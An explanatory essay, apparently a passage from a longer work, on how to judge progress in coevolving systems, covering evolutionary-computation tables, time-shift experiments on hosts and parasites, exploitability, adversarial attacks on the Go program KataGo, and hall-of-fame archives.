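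Cartlidge and Bullock cite Nolfi and Floreano's work as one example of tartan patterns being taken as support for cycling. But Nolfi and Floreano's 1998 case for cycling doesn't depend on the pattern alone. They identified the tactics, gave reasons why each one beat the one before, and recorded the generations in which the tactics came back. Random drift could also bring a tactic back, but it would not explain why the predators changed tactics in response to the prey.

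### Sampling a long run

Miconi and Channon's creatures have bodies made of jointed blocks and compete in pairs for a cube. After a fixed time, the creature closer to the cube wins, and its margin is the difference between the two distances. Each contest is a physics simulation, and a run lasts 500 generations, so a full table would take 250,000 contests. Miconi and Channon used only about every tenth champion from each population, which reduced the table to 50 by 50, or 2,500 contests.

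Sampling misses changes that come and go within ten generations. Miconi and Channon consider this a benefit as well as a drawback, because long-run trends are easier to see without the short-lived detail. But if a champion that led for only one generation is sampled, its results fill a whole row that appears to represent ten generations.

In their table, the columns represent population 1 and the rows represent population 2. Two creatures with nearly identical columns beat and lose to the same opponents, so they are probably built alike. In one run, most columns after number 12, or about generation 120, look much the same. Miconi and Channon infer that population 1 had settled on one type of creature by then and only fine-tuned it afterwards. The table also makes it easy to find breaks in an arms race, which occur wherever a champion loses to an opponent that the previous champion could beat.

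The biggest setback in this run came early. The champion of population 2 at about generation 110 beat every sampled champion of population 1, including those that evolved later. By about generation 120, a different creature had replaced it, and population 1 started to win. Miconi and Channon blame over-specialisation. The algorithm chose champions by their margin against the current opponent, and the new champion beat that opponent by more than the old one did. Population 1 then evolved a counter-strategy that defeated the new champion but would have lost to the old one. The algorithm could not have detected this weakness from the training scores, because it compared the two champions only on an opponent that both could beat.

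In another run, the opponents caused the poor result. A new and much stronger champion appeared in population 1 about halfway through, and no creature in population 2 could beat it. The algorithm therefore promoted the creature that lost by the least, which turned out to do badly against many other opponents. Miconi and Channon call this "confusion". It can produce a single bad row in the table even when most of the population is as good as before, because the row shows only the champion's results.

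### Shorter summaries

Several methods make a large table easier to read by reducing it to a curve or a list. Nolfi and Floreano averaged each row to get one score per generation. In the table of steady progress, this average rises from 0.30 to 0.70. In the cycling table, it is 0.50 in every row, so a run that keeps changing looks like one that doesn't change. In the forgetting table, it rises from 0.30 to 0.44, and the lost ability to catch hidden evaders shows up only as a dip at generation 3.

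Stanley and Miikkulainen, in *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification*, object to such totals for another reason. If strategy A defeats 499 of 500 opponents and B defeats 498, the master tournament ranks A first even if B beats A. Their alternative, the *dominance tournament*, keeps a list of dominant strategies that starts with the first generation's champion. Each later champion is added only if it beats every strategy already on the list.

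The rule also saves a great deal of computing. Stanley and Miikkulainen studied duels between simulated robots on a board with food. Some arrangements of the food favour one side, so they compared two robots by having them play 288 games, with 144 arrangements from each side of the board. Comparing all the champions of a 500-generation run with one another would take 124,750 comparisons, or about 36 million games. If the list never has more than 15 strategies, checking every champion against it takes at most 7,500 comparisons.

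The example of the 499 victories is a weak argument if "better" means better against opponents in general, because there is then more reason to call A better. The dominance tournament guards against a strategy like Miconi's player Z, which beats the leading player and loses to everyone else, because Z would also have to beat all the earlier strategies on the list. But it also excludes a champion that beats 499 opponents and loses to one old dominant strategy.

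The list doesn't show what happens between its entries either. Suppose the champions of successive generations play rock, paper, scissors, rock and so on. Paper joins the list by beating rock, but scissors can't join because it loses to rock, and nothing joins after that. The list would end the same way if the run had stopped changing after paper, or if its later champions had all been worse. A growing list is evidence of a kind of progress, but one that has stopped growing could mean that the run is cycling, has stopped changing or is producing worse champions.

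All of these methods test only the best individual of each generation, usually defined as the one with the highest score against the last elite opponent. A different definition can change the table. Bader-Natal and Pollack think that testing only the best individual makes these methods good at detecting success but poor at detecting failure. *Towards Metrics and Visualizations Sensitive to Coevolutionary Failures* (Bader-Natal and Pollack, 2005) shows one run in which the table of champions looks like a success and the table of whole populations looks like a failure. Which table to trust depends on the purpose. The champions matter to someone who wants a single good pursuer from the run, but a population that is getting worse may not produce good champions for much longer.

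Their own measure uses everyone. Each cell holds the average result of all contests between a generation of candidates (the solvers) and a generation of tests (the evaluators), counting a win as 1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1. Bader-Natal and Pollack then compare the newest candidates with the oldest ones in memory on each generation of tests. In simplified notation, the candidates' performance in generation i is

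P(i) = average over all stored test generations k of sign[E(Ci, Tk) − E(Co, Tk)]

where E is the average result, Ci the newest candidates, Co the oldest, and Tk the tests of generation k. The sign is +1 if the newest candidates do better, 0 if they do equally well and −1 if they do worse. A value of +1 means that they beat the oldest candidates' results on every generation of tests. The tests have a performance of their own, which works the same way with the roles reversed.

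If the cells of the four tables above are averages over whole populations, the summaries for the pursuers come out as follows:

| Pattern | Recorded score, first and last | Row average, first and last | Population measure, last generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady progress | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.30, 0.70 | +1 |
| Cycling | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0 |
| Forgetting | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.30, 0.44 | +0.2 |
| Loss of contact | 0.5, 0 | 0.16, 0.20 | +0.4 |

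Unlike the recorded scores, the measure distinguishes steady progress from forgetting. But it records only the direction of a change, so a gain of 0.01 counts as much as a gain of 0.5. It also ignores everything between the oldest and the newest generation. If the oldest candidates were random beginners, a population that peaked in generation 200 and then lost half its skill could still get +1.

Keeping only recent generations in memory reduces this second problem because it gives the newest candidates a harder test. But the result then depends on how many generations the experimenter keeps. Bader-Natal and Pollack warn that keeping 50 generations can give a different impression of the same run than keeping 300.

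A shorter memory also saves computing, especially when whole populations are compared. For 100 generations with 100 individuals on each side, Bader-Natal and Pollack's formulas give 30,000 contests if only the best of each generation are compared, including the contests needed to pick them, and 100 million if everyone is. Remembering only the latest 20 generations cuts the 100 million to 36 million, and storing only every tenth generation instead cuts it to 1 million.

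Bader-Natal and Pollack checked the measure on Watson and Pollack's number games, where a player's true quality is known, and report that it closely followed the external metric. This agreement is not guaranteed, because the over-specialised player in the intransitive game beat all its ancestors while its quality fell. If whole populations followed that player's path for ten steps, the average score in the full table would rise from about 0.05 for the first generation to 0.95 for the last, counting ties as half a win. Every new champion would join the dominance list, and the population measure would be +1 from the second generation on.

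### One run's own history

These methods correctly show that the players beat their ancestors. But every opponent in a generation table comes from the same run, so even a perfect table is evidence of historical progress, not global progress.

Nolfi and Floreano's robots show that a good record against earlier generations doesn't guarantee success against new opponents. When the prey had a camera, the master tournament showed clear progress on both sides. Nolfi and Floreano then held each of the best robots fixed and evolved new opponents against it from scratch. Within 100 generations, the newcomers reached optimal or nearly optimal results. Each newcomer had to beat only one robot, so their success doesn't prove that the original robots were weak in general, but it does show that a simple strategy could defeat them. Robots with cameras that trained against an archive of past opponents showed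 a larger increase in the master tournament, but they tended to lose to those trained without the archive.

Champions from the same run can have equally perfect records and still perform very differently against other opponents. In Miconi and Channon's first run, the champions from about generations 110, 340 and 360 all beat every sampled opponent. Against creatures from other runs, the two later champions won almost every contest, while the earliest won far fewer.

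## What have biologists found by testing hosts against parasites from other times?

Cartlidge and Bullock remarked that, in nature, contests between organisms from different times would require cloning or time travel. Biologists can do something close to this with some small organisms by reviving them. Many bacteria and viruses survive freezing, and water fleas leave dormant eggs that can still hatch after decades in the mud. In a *time-shift experiment*, biologists test the revived organisms against opponents that lived long before or after them.

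The experimenter holds one side fixed in time and varies the other, as in a single row or column of a generation table. For example, they might expose hosts from year 10 to parasites from years 5, 10 and 15. The usual score is *infectivity*, the share of hosts that the parasites infect.

### Two processes behind one flat line

*The evolution of bacterial resistance against bacteriophages in the horse chestnut phyllosphere* notes that the Red Queen effect may keep infection rates almost constant over time when hosts and parasites come from the same date. Two processes can produce this result.

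In *arms-race dynamics*, hosts and parasites both accumulate improvements. The review *Factors Affecting Phage–Bacteria Coevolution Dynamics* describes the outcome as a hierarchy, in which newer hosts resist every parasite that older hosts resisted, plus others. Hosts therefore do best against past parasites and worst against future ones.

In *fluctuating selection dynamics*, a parasite has to match its host's type to infect it. Parasites that match the most common host type spread and harm those hosts most. Rarer host types then become common, until parasites that match them spread in turn. Each side's success against opponents from another time therefore rises and falls with the time gap, and neither side gains a lasting advantage.

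Suppose that there are four types of host, and that each parasite can infect only one of them. Every year, one type makes up 70% of the hosts and the others 10% each, and the four types take turns at being common. The parasites keep pace, so in any year their types have the same shares as the hosts'. Parasites then infect 0.52 of the hosts of their own year (0.7 × 0.7 + 3 × 0.1 × 0.1), but only 0.16 of the hosts of a year in which a different type was common. The table compares this with an arms race in which infectivity rises by 0.1 for every year that the parasites are ahead:

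| Parasites come from | Infectivity in an arms race | Infectivity under fluctuating selection |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years earlier | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| 2 years earlier | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| The same year | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 2 years later | 0.72 | 0.16 |
| 4 years later | 0.92 | 0.52 |

Someone who recorded only present-day infections would get 0.52 every year in both cases. In the arms race, parasites from four years in the future would infect nearly all of today's hosts, while under fluctuating selection they would do exactly as well as today's parasites.

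### Bacteria and viruses in the laboratory

Buckling and Rainey (2002), in *Antagonistic coevolution between a bacterium and a bacteriophage*, studied the soil bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and a phage (a virus that infects bacteria). In experiments of this kind, biologists regularly move a small sample of the culture into fresh medium, where the bacteria and phage multiply again, and freeze some of the culture for later tests. Two transfers take about 14 bacterial generations.

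*Host–parasite coevolution and patterns of adaptation across time and space* (Gandon, Buckling and colleagues, 2008) summarises experiments in which phages from two transfers in the past infected fewer bacteria than contemporary phages, and phages from two transfers in the future infected more. Buckling and Rainey also tested much longer gaps, in steps of ten transfers (roughly 70 generations), and the results were again consistent with an arms race.

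### Water fleas in pond mud

In *Host–parasite 'Red Queen' dynamics archived in pond sediment* (2007), Decaestecker, Gaba and colleagues looked for coevolution outside the laboratory. They took two cores of mud from a shallow pond in Heverlee, Belgium, where the water flea *Daphnia magna* lives with *Pasteuria ramosa*, a bacterium that sterilises it. The deepest layer they used was up to about 39 years old, and each 2-centimetre layer covered two to four years. They hatched water fleas from the dormant eggs in each layer and bred them as clones. To recover the parasite, they exposed other water fleas to the mud and collected spores from those that fell ill.

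Water fleas from each layer were then exposed to parasites from the layer below (the past), their own layer and the layer above (the future). Average infectivity was 0.55 for past parasites, 0.65 for contemporary ones and 0.57 for future ones. Future parasites therefore did only slightly better than past ones, although in a simple arms race they should have done best. This makes sense if parasites must match their hosts, and later work supports that. According to *Rapid evolution of a large structural polymorphism during a bacterial epidemic*, each water-flea clone is either completely resistant or completely susceptible to a given strain of *Pasteuria*.

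The evidence for the difference of about 0.1 is not very strong. Contemporary parasites did better than past ones at 10 of the 13 depths tested and better than future ones at 11, and the overall effect of the time shift was only just significant (P = 0.05). Most of the support came from the first core, which yielded up to three parasite samples per layer. The second core, which yielded one per layer, showed no significant effect on its own. Decaestecker and colleagues suspect that differences between individual parasite samples obscured the pattern there.

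Parasites' ability to infect hosts from their own time showed no net change over the whole period, but in the same pairings, parasites from more recent layers produced more spores and reduced their hosts' fertility more. Decaestecker and colleagues suggest that this happened because the parasite adapted. However, both host and parasite change from one contemporary pairing to the next, so the hosts might instead have become easier to exploit. Decaestecker and colleagues also mention that parasites isolated with a standard set of host clones had shown no increase in spore production. That counts against a general increase in the parasite's productivity, but the increase could still depend on the particular hosts.

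Gandon and colleagues see a similar pattern in a patient with chronic hepatitis C. Blood plasma taken from him in 1990 neutralised neither the virus he had carried in 1977 nor the one he carried in 1990. Plasma taken a year later neutralised the 1990 virus but not the 1977 one. This is only one patient, and the samples do not show whether the 1977 type of virus ever came back, as it would in a full cycle.

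### How the time gap changes the answer

Fluctuating selection can look like an arms race if the samples are too close together in time. Gandon and colleagues demonstrate this with a model in which hosts and parasites each have two types, whose shares rise and fall in regular waves. The parasites' wave follows the hosts' wave after a delay. If the parasites come from D generations after the hosts, their average infectivity is

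W(D) = 0.5 + a·cos(2π(D − L)/T)

where T is the length of a full cycle, L is the parasites' delay and a depends on the size of the swings. Infectivity is highest at D = L, because parasites from L generations later have had just enough time to adapt to these hosts.

With a cycle of 20 generations, a delay of 2 and the largest possible swings (a = 0.25), the same populations give three different pictures:

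| Gap between samples | Past parasites | Contemporary parasites | Future parasites | Apparent pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 generations | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.75 | Arms race |
| 10 generations | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Fluctuating selection |
| 18 generations | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.58 | Parasites getting worse |

Contemporary parasites do best only if the gap is longer than 2L and shorter than T − 2L, here between 4 and 16 generations. No gap meets both conditions unless the delay L is less than a quarter of the cycle T. Gandon and colleagues therefore infer that the water fleas' parasite tracks its host closely, perhaps because it is under stronger selection or has more genetic variation.

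Mixing organisms from different generations can also shrink the measured difference. A layer of mud may contain 10 to 20 generations of water fleas. In the example above, pooling 10 generations into each sample reduces the contrast in the middle row from 0.70 versus 0.30 to 0.58 versus 0.42, and pooling 20 removes it completely. The swings in the Belgian pond may therefore have been larger than the measured difference.

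Decaestecker and colleagues ran a simulation in which parasites from the near future were the most infective. When they averaged over about 11 generations, contemporary parasites became the most infective, a change they attributed to the averaging. Gandon and colleagues point out that thicker layers are also further apart, and they suspect that the longer gap caused the change. In their model, averaging flattens the curve without changing its shape.

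### From one pattern to the other

Gandon and colleagues suggested that an arms race might turn into fluctuating selection. The first mutations to spread may help against almost every opponent, but once both sides have them, mutations that work against still more opponents may be increasingly harmful in other ways. A time-shift test after long coevolution could detect the change.

Hall and colleagues, in *Host-parasite coevolutionary arms races give way to fluctuating selection* (2011), found such a change in the same bacterium and phage that Buckling and Rainey had used. The arms race slowed, which they attribute to the growing disadvantage of being a generalist, a bacterium that resists many phages or a phage that infects many bacteria. Fluctuating selection was present throughout and became more important as the arms race slowed.

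If an arms race slows because resistance lowers the bacteria's fitness, reducing that loss of fitness should keep the race going. Lopez Pascua, Hall and colleagues (2014), in *Higher resources decrease fluctuating selection during host–parasite coevolution*, tested this on 12 populations of the same two organisms, six with plenty of nutrients and six with a tenth of that amount. They isolated 20 bacteria and 20 phages from each population at each of six time points and tested every phage on every bacterium from the same population, for a total of 14,400 tests per population. Phages did better against past bacteria than against future ones, as in an arms race, in five of the six high-nutrient populations but only two of the six low-nutrient ones.

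Three of the poorly fed populations followed neither simple pattern. Their bacteria gained or lost resistance to many phages at once, but the gains did not last. The phages' infectivity also varied, and neither resistance nor infectivity showed an overall trend.

Physical mixing can also affect which pattern appears. Gómez, Ashby and Buckling (2015), in *Population mixing promotes arms race host–parasite coevolution*, grew the bacterium and phage in compost. When they left the compost alone or stirred it once a day, the bacteria were most resistant to contemporary phages, which indicates fluctuating selection. When they shook the compost continuously in water, resistance and infectivity both rose over time, as in an arms race. Gómez and colleagues think that mixing favours broad resistance because bacteria meet more phages. Adding nutrients increased the density of bacteria but did not produce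 an arms race.

In the compost, the hosts had the advantage over parasites from their own time, while in the pond the parasites had the advantage. Both results are possible in Gandon and colleagues' model, because the hosts have the advantage if the parasites lag by between a quarter and half of a cycle.

An arms race can also stop because one side has won. *Population size changes and selection drive patterns of parallel evolution* describes experiments in which algae repeatedly evolved resistance to a virus and the virus repeatedly overcame it. Around day 45, a type of alga appeared that resisted every virus from its own population, including viruses from later in the experiment. The virus still survived, because resistant algae grow more slowly and some susceptible ones remained for it to infect.

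### Gaps in the evidence

Lopez Pascua and colleagues used six time points, which is unusual, as many studies have only three. Gómez and colleagues, for example, tested bacteria and phages from day 9 against opponents from one earlier day, from day 9 and from day 14. Three points cannot show a complete cycle, and researchers can mistake part of a cycle for an arms race. Averaging over replicates may also hide cycles. If one population peaks while another is at its low point, their average is flat, so Gómez and colleagues call their own test for fluctuating selection highly conservative.

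With few samples, researchers may also have to pool different time gaps. *CRISPR-Cas immunity leads to a coevolutionary arms race* reports tests on bacteria and phages from days 1, 4 and 9, so its "past" pairings combine gaps of three, five and eight days. If infectivity rises and falls within a week, pooling these pairings could cancel out the changes.

The organisms that biologists revive may not represent those that once lived. The water-flea study could include only eggs that hatched and parasites that could infect at least one of the 16 or 20 clones exposed to the mud. Decaestecker and colleagues also lost several parasite samples while multiplying them, and they describe their dating of the layers as rough. Lopez Pascua and colleagues isolated their phages on ancestral bacteria, so they could not collect any phage that could no longer infect those bacteria. An earlier study had found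 such phages to be rare, but if they were common, leaving them out would make the phage population look more general than it was and could hide fluctuating selection.

A time-shift experiment also needs a host and a parasite that survive together. *Bacteria–phage (co)evolution is constrained in a synthetic community across multiple bacteria–phage pairs* reports that only one of the pairs studied coexisted for eight weeks in all conditions, so the researchers could characterise coevolution only in that pair. Pairs in which one side quickly eliminates the other are therefore likely to be missing from the evidence.

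The result can also depend on which trait is measured. In *Population size impacts host–pathogen coevolution*, host fertility was consistent with fluctuating selection in large populations but not in small ones. Host death rates in the same time-shift tests did not differ significantly between population sizes.

Laboratory cultures also leave out much of what shapes coevolution in the wild. Shaking a flask alone can change the pattern, and few wild bacteria live in such well-mixed conditions. Sediment preserves organisms that evolved under natural conditions, but biologists still have to test them in jars. Decaestecker and colleagues add that predators or other enemies may influence a host so strongly that its coevolution with one parasite can't be detected.

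## How does a system fare against opponents it has never met?

A model that labels all its training images correctly may have memorised them, so researchers test it on images they kept out of training. A player's record against opponents from its own run is like a score on training images, because selection favoured players that beat those opponents. Some players may have learned only how to beat them. Miconi and Channon say that judging a player only by such opponents confuses the training set with the test set.

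The comparison is inexact because a generation table also contains opponents that evolved after the player, which it never met. But these opponents descend from earlier ones and often compete in much the same way. In Miconi and Channon's first run, most champions of population 1 after about generation 120 seemed to be one type of creature, so beating dozens of them may prove little more than beating one.

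### Opponents from other runs

A second run started from a different random population produces opponents with a separate history. Miconi treats testing players from one run against players from another as a step from historical towards global progress.

Miconi and Channon compared two runs, each with two populations and 50 sampled champions per population. Each champion faced the 150 champions of the other three populations, 50 from its own run and 100 from the other. The first run's champions from about generations 340 and 360 far outscored the one from generation 110, and also did much better than three from about generations 280, 290 and 300. All six had won their 50 contests within their own run, so the difference came entirely from the 100 contests against the other run.

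Perfect records were also misleading when Miconi and Channon compared the two runs. In population 1 of the second run, three champions beat every sampled opponent from their own run, which no champion in population 1 of the first run did. Yet from about generation 100 on, all the champions in the second run's population 1 scored much lower across runs than those in the first run's population 1. One of the three with perfect records was the creature that appeared halfway through the run and that no rival could beat, probably because its rivals were weak.

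Two runs are a small sample, and the 100 contests with the other run may involve only a few distinct types of opponent. More runs would help, but separate runs of one method can share a weakness. Suppose every simulated pursuer has a camera that can't see backwards. An evader that circled behind the pursuer and stayed there would always escape, but if no run has produced such an evader, tests across runs won't reveal the blind spot.

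### Exploitability

Game theorists have a measure that doesn't depend on which opponents happen to be available. *Exploitability* is how much the best possible opponent can gain against a given player. It applies most simply to two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Let v(x, e) be player x's average payoff against opponent e, and let v\* be the value of the game, the most that any player can guarantee itself on average. Then

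exploitability(x) = v\* − min over all e of v(x, e)

An opponent that achieves this minimum is a *best response* to x. A player with zero exploitability is part of a Nash equilibrium.

A rock-paper-scissors player might choose rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, so the value of the game is 0.

| Opponent always plays | Opponent wins | Opponent loses | Opponent's average gain |
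|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Paper | 0.50 | 0.25 | +0.25 |
| Scissors | 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.25 |

If a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock 50% of the time and paper and scissors 25% each, the best response is to play paper every time. With a win worth 1 point and a loss worth −1, that response wins an average of 0.25 points per game, which is the player's exploitability. If the player later cuts rock to 40% and raises the other two to 30%, its exploitability falls to 0.10. This is progress on a fixed scale because exploitability doesn't depend on which opponents the player has met. But the player's average win against opponents that always play scissors also falls from 0.25 to 0.10 per game, so if most of its opponents do this, its average score drops even though its worst case has improved.

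In games such as poker, the two seats may have different values. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, measure how far a system falls short of each seat's value against a best response, then average the two shortfalls. The seats' values are equal and opposite, so they cancel in the average. The calculation therefore needs only the amount a best response wins from each seat, even if nobody has solved the game.

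A match against an excellent player can understate how exploitable a system is. In rock-paper-scissors, a player that always chooses rock draws on average with the equilibrium player, but it would lose every time to paper. Timbers and colleagues found a similar gap in Leduc poker, a very small version of the game. A near-equilibrium player won 0.72 per game against a player trained by a standard learning method, while best responses would have won 2.39. The trained player was therefore slightly more exploitable than one that acted at random (2.37).

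### Training a challenger

Finding an exact best response requires searching the full game. Timbers and colleagues describe this as barely feasible for two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has about 10^14 decision points. Go has about 10^170. They instead freeze the player and train a challenger against it. Because the frozen player doesn't change, it can be treated as part of the challenger's environment, and the challenger can be trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. The challenger searches ahead at each move, using the frozen player's own strategy to predict its replies.

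The challenger's winnings are a lower bound on exploitability, because the best possible opponent wins at least as much. If the challenger wins nothing, the system may not be exploitable, or the challenger's training may have failed. For example, a challenger that had learned only to play rock would win nothing on average against the biased player above, whose exploitability is 0.25.

In Leduc poker and Liar's Dice, where the exact answer is known, neural-network challengers won between 86% and 97% of the possible winnings. In no-limit Texas hold'em with a restricted choice of bets, Timbers and colleagues compared their challenger with an older method that uses a hand-made rule for poker. The challenger won 69% of the possible winnings against a player that always calls and 99% against one that acts at random, while the older method won 99% and 65%, respectively. Each result is a lower bound,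 so it makes sense to run several methods and keep the highest result.

Timbers and colleagues also trained a chess program. A challenger learned to beat an early version of it, but not versions with at least twice as much training. The finished program was still far from perfect, as it couldn't beat the chess engine Stockfish above level 5. Timbers and colleagues suspect that the challenger, which started from random play, never won a game against the later versions and so had nothing to learn from. Its failure is therefore poor evidence that those versions couldn't be exploited.

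Exploitability alone can be too crude a measure. In chess, a strong program that loses to one clever line of play has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns, because the best opponent beats both every time. Timbers and colleagues suggest also measuring how much training a challenger needs to beat each program. That would separate the two, but the result would depend on the challenger's learning method.

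*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a trained challenger to compare several methods of training players. Methods that train against a population of opponents mostly produced players harder to exploit than one trained alone. But the challenger eventually won more than half its games against the players from every method, so none had reached an equilibrium. The higher the challenger's win rate against a player, the further that player was from equilibrium.

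### The KataGo adversaries

The best-known test of this kind involved KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for Go, a board game in which players place stones and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo learned by playing against itself. It chooses moves by combining a neural network's evaluations with a search through possible continuations, and the amount of search per move is measured in *visits*.

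In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained adversaries against frozen copies of KataGo. The adversaries could only place stones or pass, like any other player. During training, they could query KataGo's network to predict its moves, but they could not see its weights. They started from random play and faced early versions of KataGo, then later ones, and eventually versions with more search.

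The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Timbers and colleagues' challenger had beaten another Go program similarly, through a scoring rule that counts stones human players would remove as dead. A critic could reasonably call both results technicalities. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while that could still affect the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

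Wang and colleagues trained a second adversary against this corrected version, using about 14% as much compute as KataGo's training took. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large group of stones in a ring, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary won all 1,048 games against the corrected KataGo when KataGo played without search. It also won 97% of its games against the original KataGo with 4,096 visits, a setting at which Wang and colleagues estimate KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on good home hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

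Amateurs beat both adversaries. KataGo therefore resembles Miconi's player A, which beats everyone except Z, and the ring-building adversary resembles Z. People can learn this adversary's method, unlike a lucky sequence of moves. A Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team studied the adversary's games and then won over 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

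Other superhuman Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the same adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. People have also used the method by hand against several more programs. Different teams trained these programs, but all used similar kinds of self-play. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of later work on these attacks, KataGo's developer explains that ring-shaped groups are rare in self-play, so the network gets too little data to learn them well. For the same reason, a tournament among such programs would rarely test the weakness. According to KataGo's training site, which rates new networks by games against other KataGo networks, the ratings may be "mildly inflated" as a result.

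### Attempts at defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began running a small share of its training games, initially 0.08%, from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. By May 2023, the old adversary won none of 50 games against a new network, even when the network used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of its games against the same network at 4,096 visits with a slightly different version of the attack.

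Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later KataGo networks and tried two more defences. One was to alternate between training the program against an adversary and training the adversary against the improved program, for nine rounds. The other was to replace KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The table shows how often newly trained or retrained adversaries won:

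| Program | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, more such training | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The adversary's win rate against KataGo rose from 47% to 65% between May and December 2023, but the adversary had also trained more, so the rise doesn't show that KataGo got worse. *Beyond the Board* also reports that the adversary's win rate against the December network fell to 27% when KataGo used 65,536 visits.

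Another adversary found a weakness in the December network unrelated to rings. It set up positions in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and then could not recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. This won 91% of games at 512 visits but worked less well when KataGo searched more.

Tseng and colleagues played the adversaries from all nine rounds against every version of the program, in effect producing a generation table. Given at least 16 visits, each version usually beat the adversary it had trained against and all earlier ones. Adversaries also did well against earlier versions of the program, so both sides seemed to improve steadily. To test the final version, the researchers trained a new adversary that had never played the intermediate versions. It won 81% of games at 512 visits, using a ring attack like earlier adversaries, and its training took less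 than 5% of the compute used to train the final version.

At 4,096 visits, however, the new adversary won only 4% of its games, and its training had stopped producing gains. The last adversary from the nine rounds, which had trained for longer, won 42% against the same version with sixteen times as many visits. The 4% result alone could have made the final version look nearly safe when it searched enough.

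The transformer's defeat suggests that convolutional networks are not the cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play, because a program that only plays opponents of equal strength may gain little from exploring unusual positions. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports better results from a network that combines the two designs. In tests based on 24 games by the original adversary, the mixed network cut the attack's success rate from 70% to 24%. But Ju, Wu and colleagues did not train a new adversary against it, and KataGo's own defence had also held against the original adversary until Wang and colleagues retrained the attacker.

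The newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. The KataGo project has since released stronger networks, including two in March and April 2026, and the attacks' win rates may not apply to them.

### Lack of progress, or a gap between average and worst case?

The defeats are some reason to doubt that KataGo's training made it better at Go in general. Amateurs can learn to defend against a ring attack from a short explanation, and the variants that defeat KataGo look similar to them. KataGo trained on many examples of the attack and still failed on new variants. It seems to have learned to judge the positions that arise in its own games, without learning a general rule for when a group of stones is safe. This weakness could not show up in its rising ratings, because the opponents came from the same kind of training.

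Still, later KataGo networks beat earlier ones, and KataGo outplays professionals in ordinary games. Wang and colleagues note that it was bound to have weak spots because nobody can compute perfect play in Go. Every Go player, human or machine, has such weak spots, so finding one doesn't show that a player has made no progress. The ring attack also took a lot of computation to discover. The second adversary required more than 2,200 days of work on a high-end graphics processor, and Wang and colleagues know of no one else who had used the attack since KataGo's release in 2019.

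The second reading is more convincing as an account of average strength, but it doesn't show whether the worst case has improved too. Win rates aren't enough to judge that if the adversaries had different amounts of training. The compute needed to reach a given win rate is a better guide, and here the evidence is mixed. After the nine rounds of defence, a new adversary needed about 500 processor-days to win over 60% of games at 256 visits, less than the original adversary had needed against the undefended program. At 4,096 visits, the defended program was much harder to beat. The defence therefore seems to have helped mainly when the program could search a lot.

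Average strength also depends on the opponents. Before Wang and colleagues published the ring attack, hardly anyone who played KataGo would have tried it, so it had almost no effect on the program's average results. Once people learned it, the same frozen network would probably lose more games.

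## Does training against an archive of past opponents bring real progress?

KataGo's developer defended the program against the ring attack by training it on positions from that attack. Researchers in evolutionary computation have used a similar idea since the 1990s. They store past opponents in an *archive*, or *hall of fame*, and make each new generation play against them. This should stop a population from forgetting how to beat old opponents, and so make cycling less likely. Experiments have had mixed results on whether it also makes the population better against opponents outside the archive.

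### How a hall of fame works

Rosin and Belew introduced the hall of fame in *New Methods for Competitive Coevolution* (1997). Many evolutionary algorithms copy their best individuals unchanged into the next generation, so as not to lose their genes. In a passage that Nolfi and Floreano quote, Rosin and Belew give a second reason to save good individuals, which is to go on testing newcomers against them. In the pursuit game, each generation of pursuers goes through four steps:

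1. The pursuers chase evaders from the current generation.
2. Each pursuer also chases a random sample of the evaders in the archive.
3. The computer combines the results of both sets of chases, and the best pursuers leave offspring.
4. The best evader of the generation goes into the archive. The archived copy never changes and serves only as an opponent.

The evaders go through the same steps with an archive of pursuers.

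In the earlier example, selection without an archive would replace the original pursuer with the right-leaner, which does better against current evaders. If half the chases are against archived evaders that dodge left, the original has a higher average than the right-leaner, so selection keeps it. But the charger would replace them both, because the archive contains no evader that exposes its weakness by doubling back.

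*Co-Evolving a Go-Playing Neural Network* (Lubberts and Miikkulainen, 2001) describes two other techniques that Rosin and Belew combined with the hall of fame. In *competitive fitness sharing*, all the players that beat a given opponent split one point equally. A pursuer that catches an evader nobody else can catch gets a full point, while one that catches nine easy evaders, each also caught by nine other pursuers, gets only 0.9. This keeps unusual skills in the population. *Shared sampling* picks a small but varied set of opponents. It starts with the opponent that won most often, then adds the one that did best against the players the first could not beat, and so on.

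Rosin and Belew tried the three techniques on Nim, in which players take turns removing objects from heaps, and on three-dimensional tic-tac-toe. In their summary of the results, Nolfi and Floreano say that a hall of fame may in some cases work better than competing only against opponents from the same or the previous generation.

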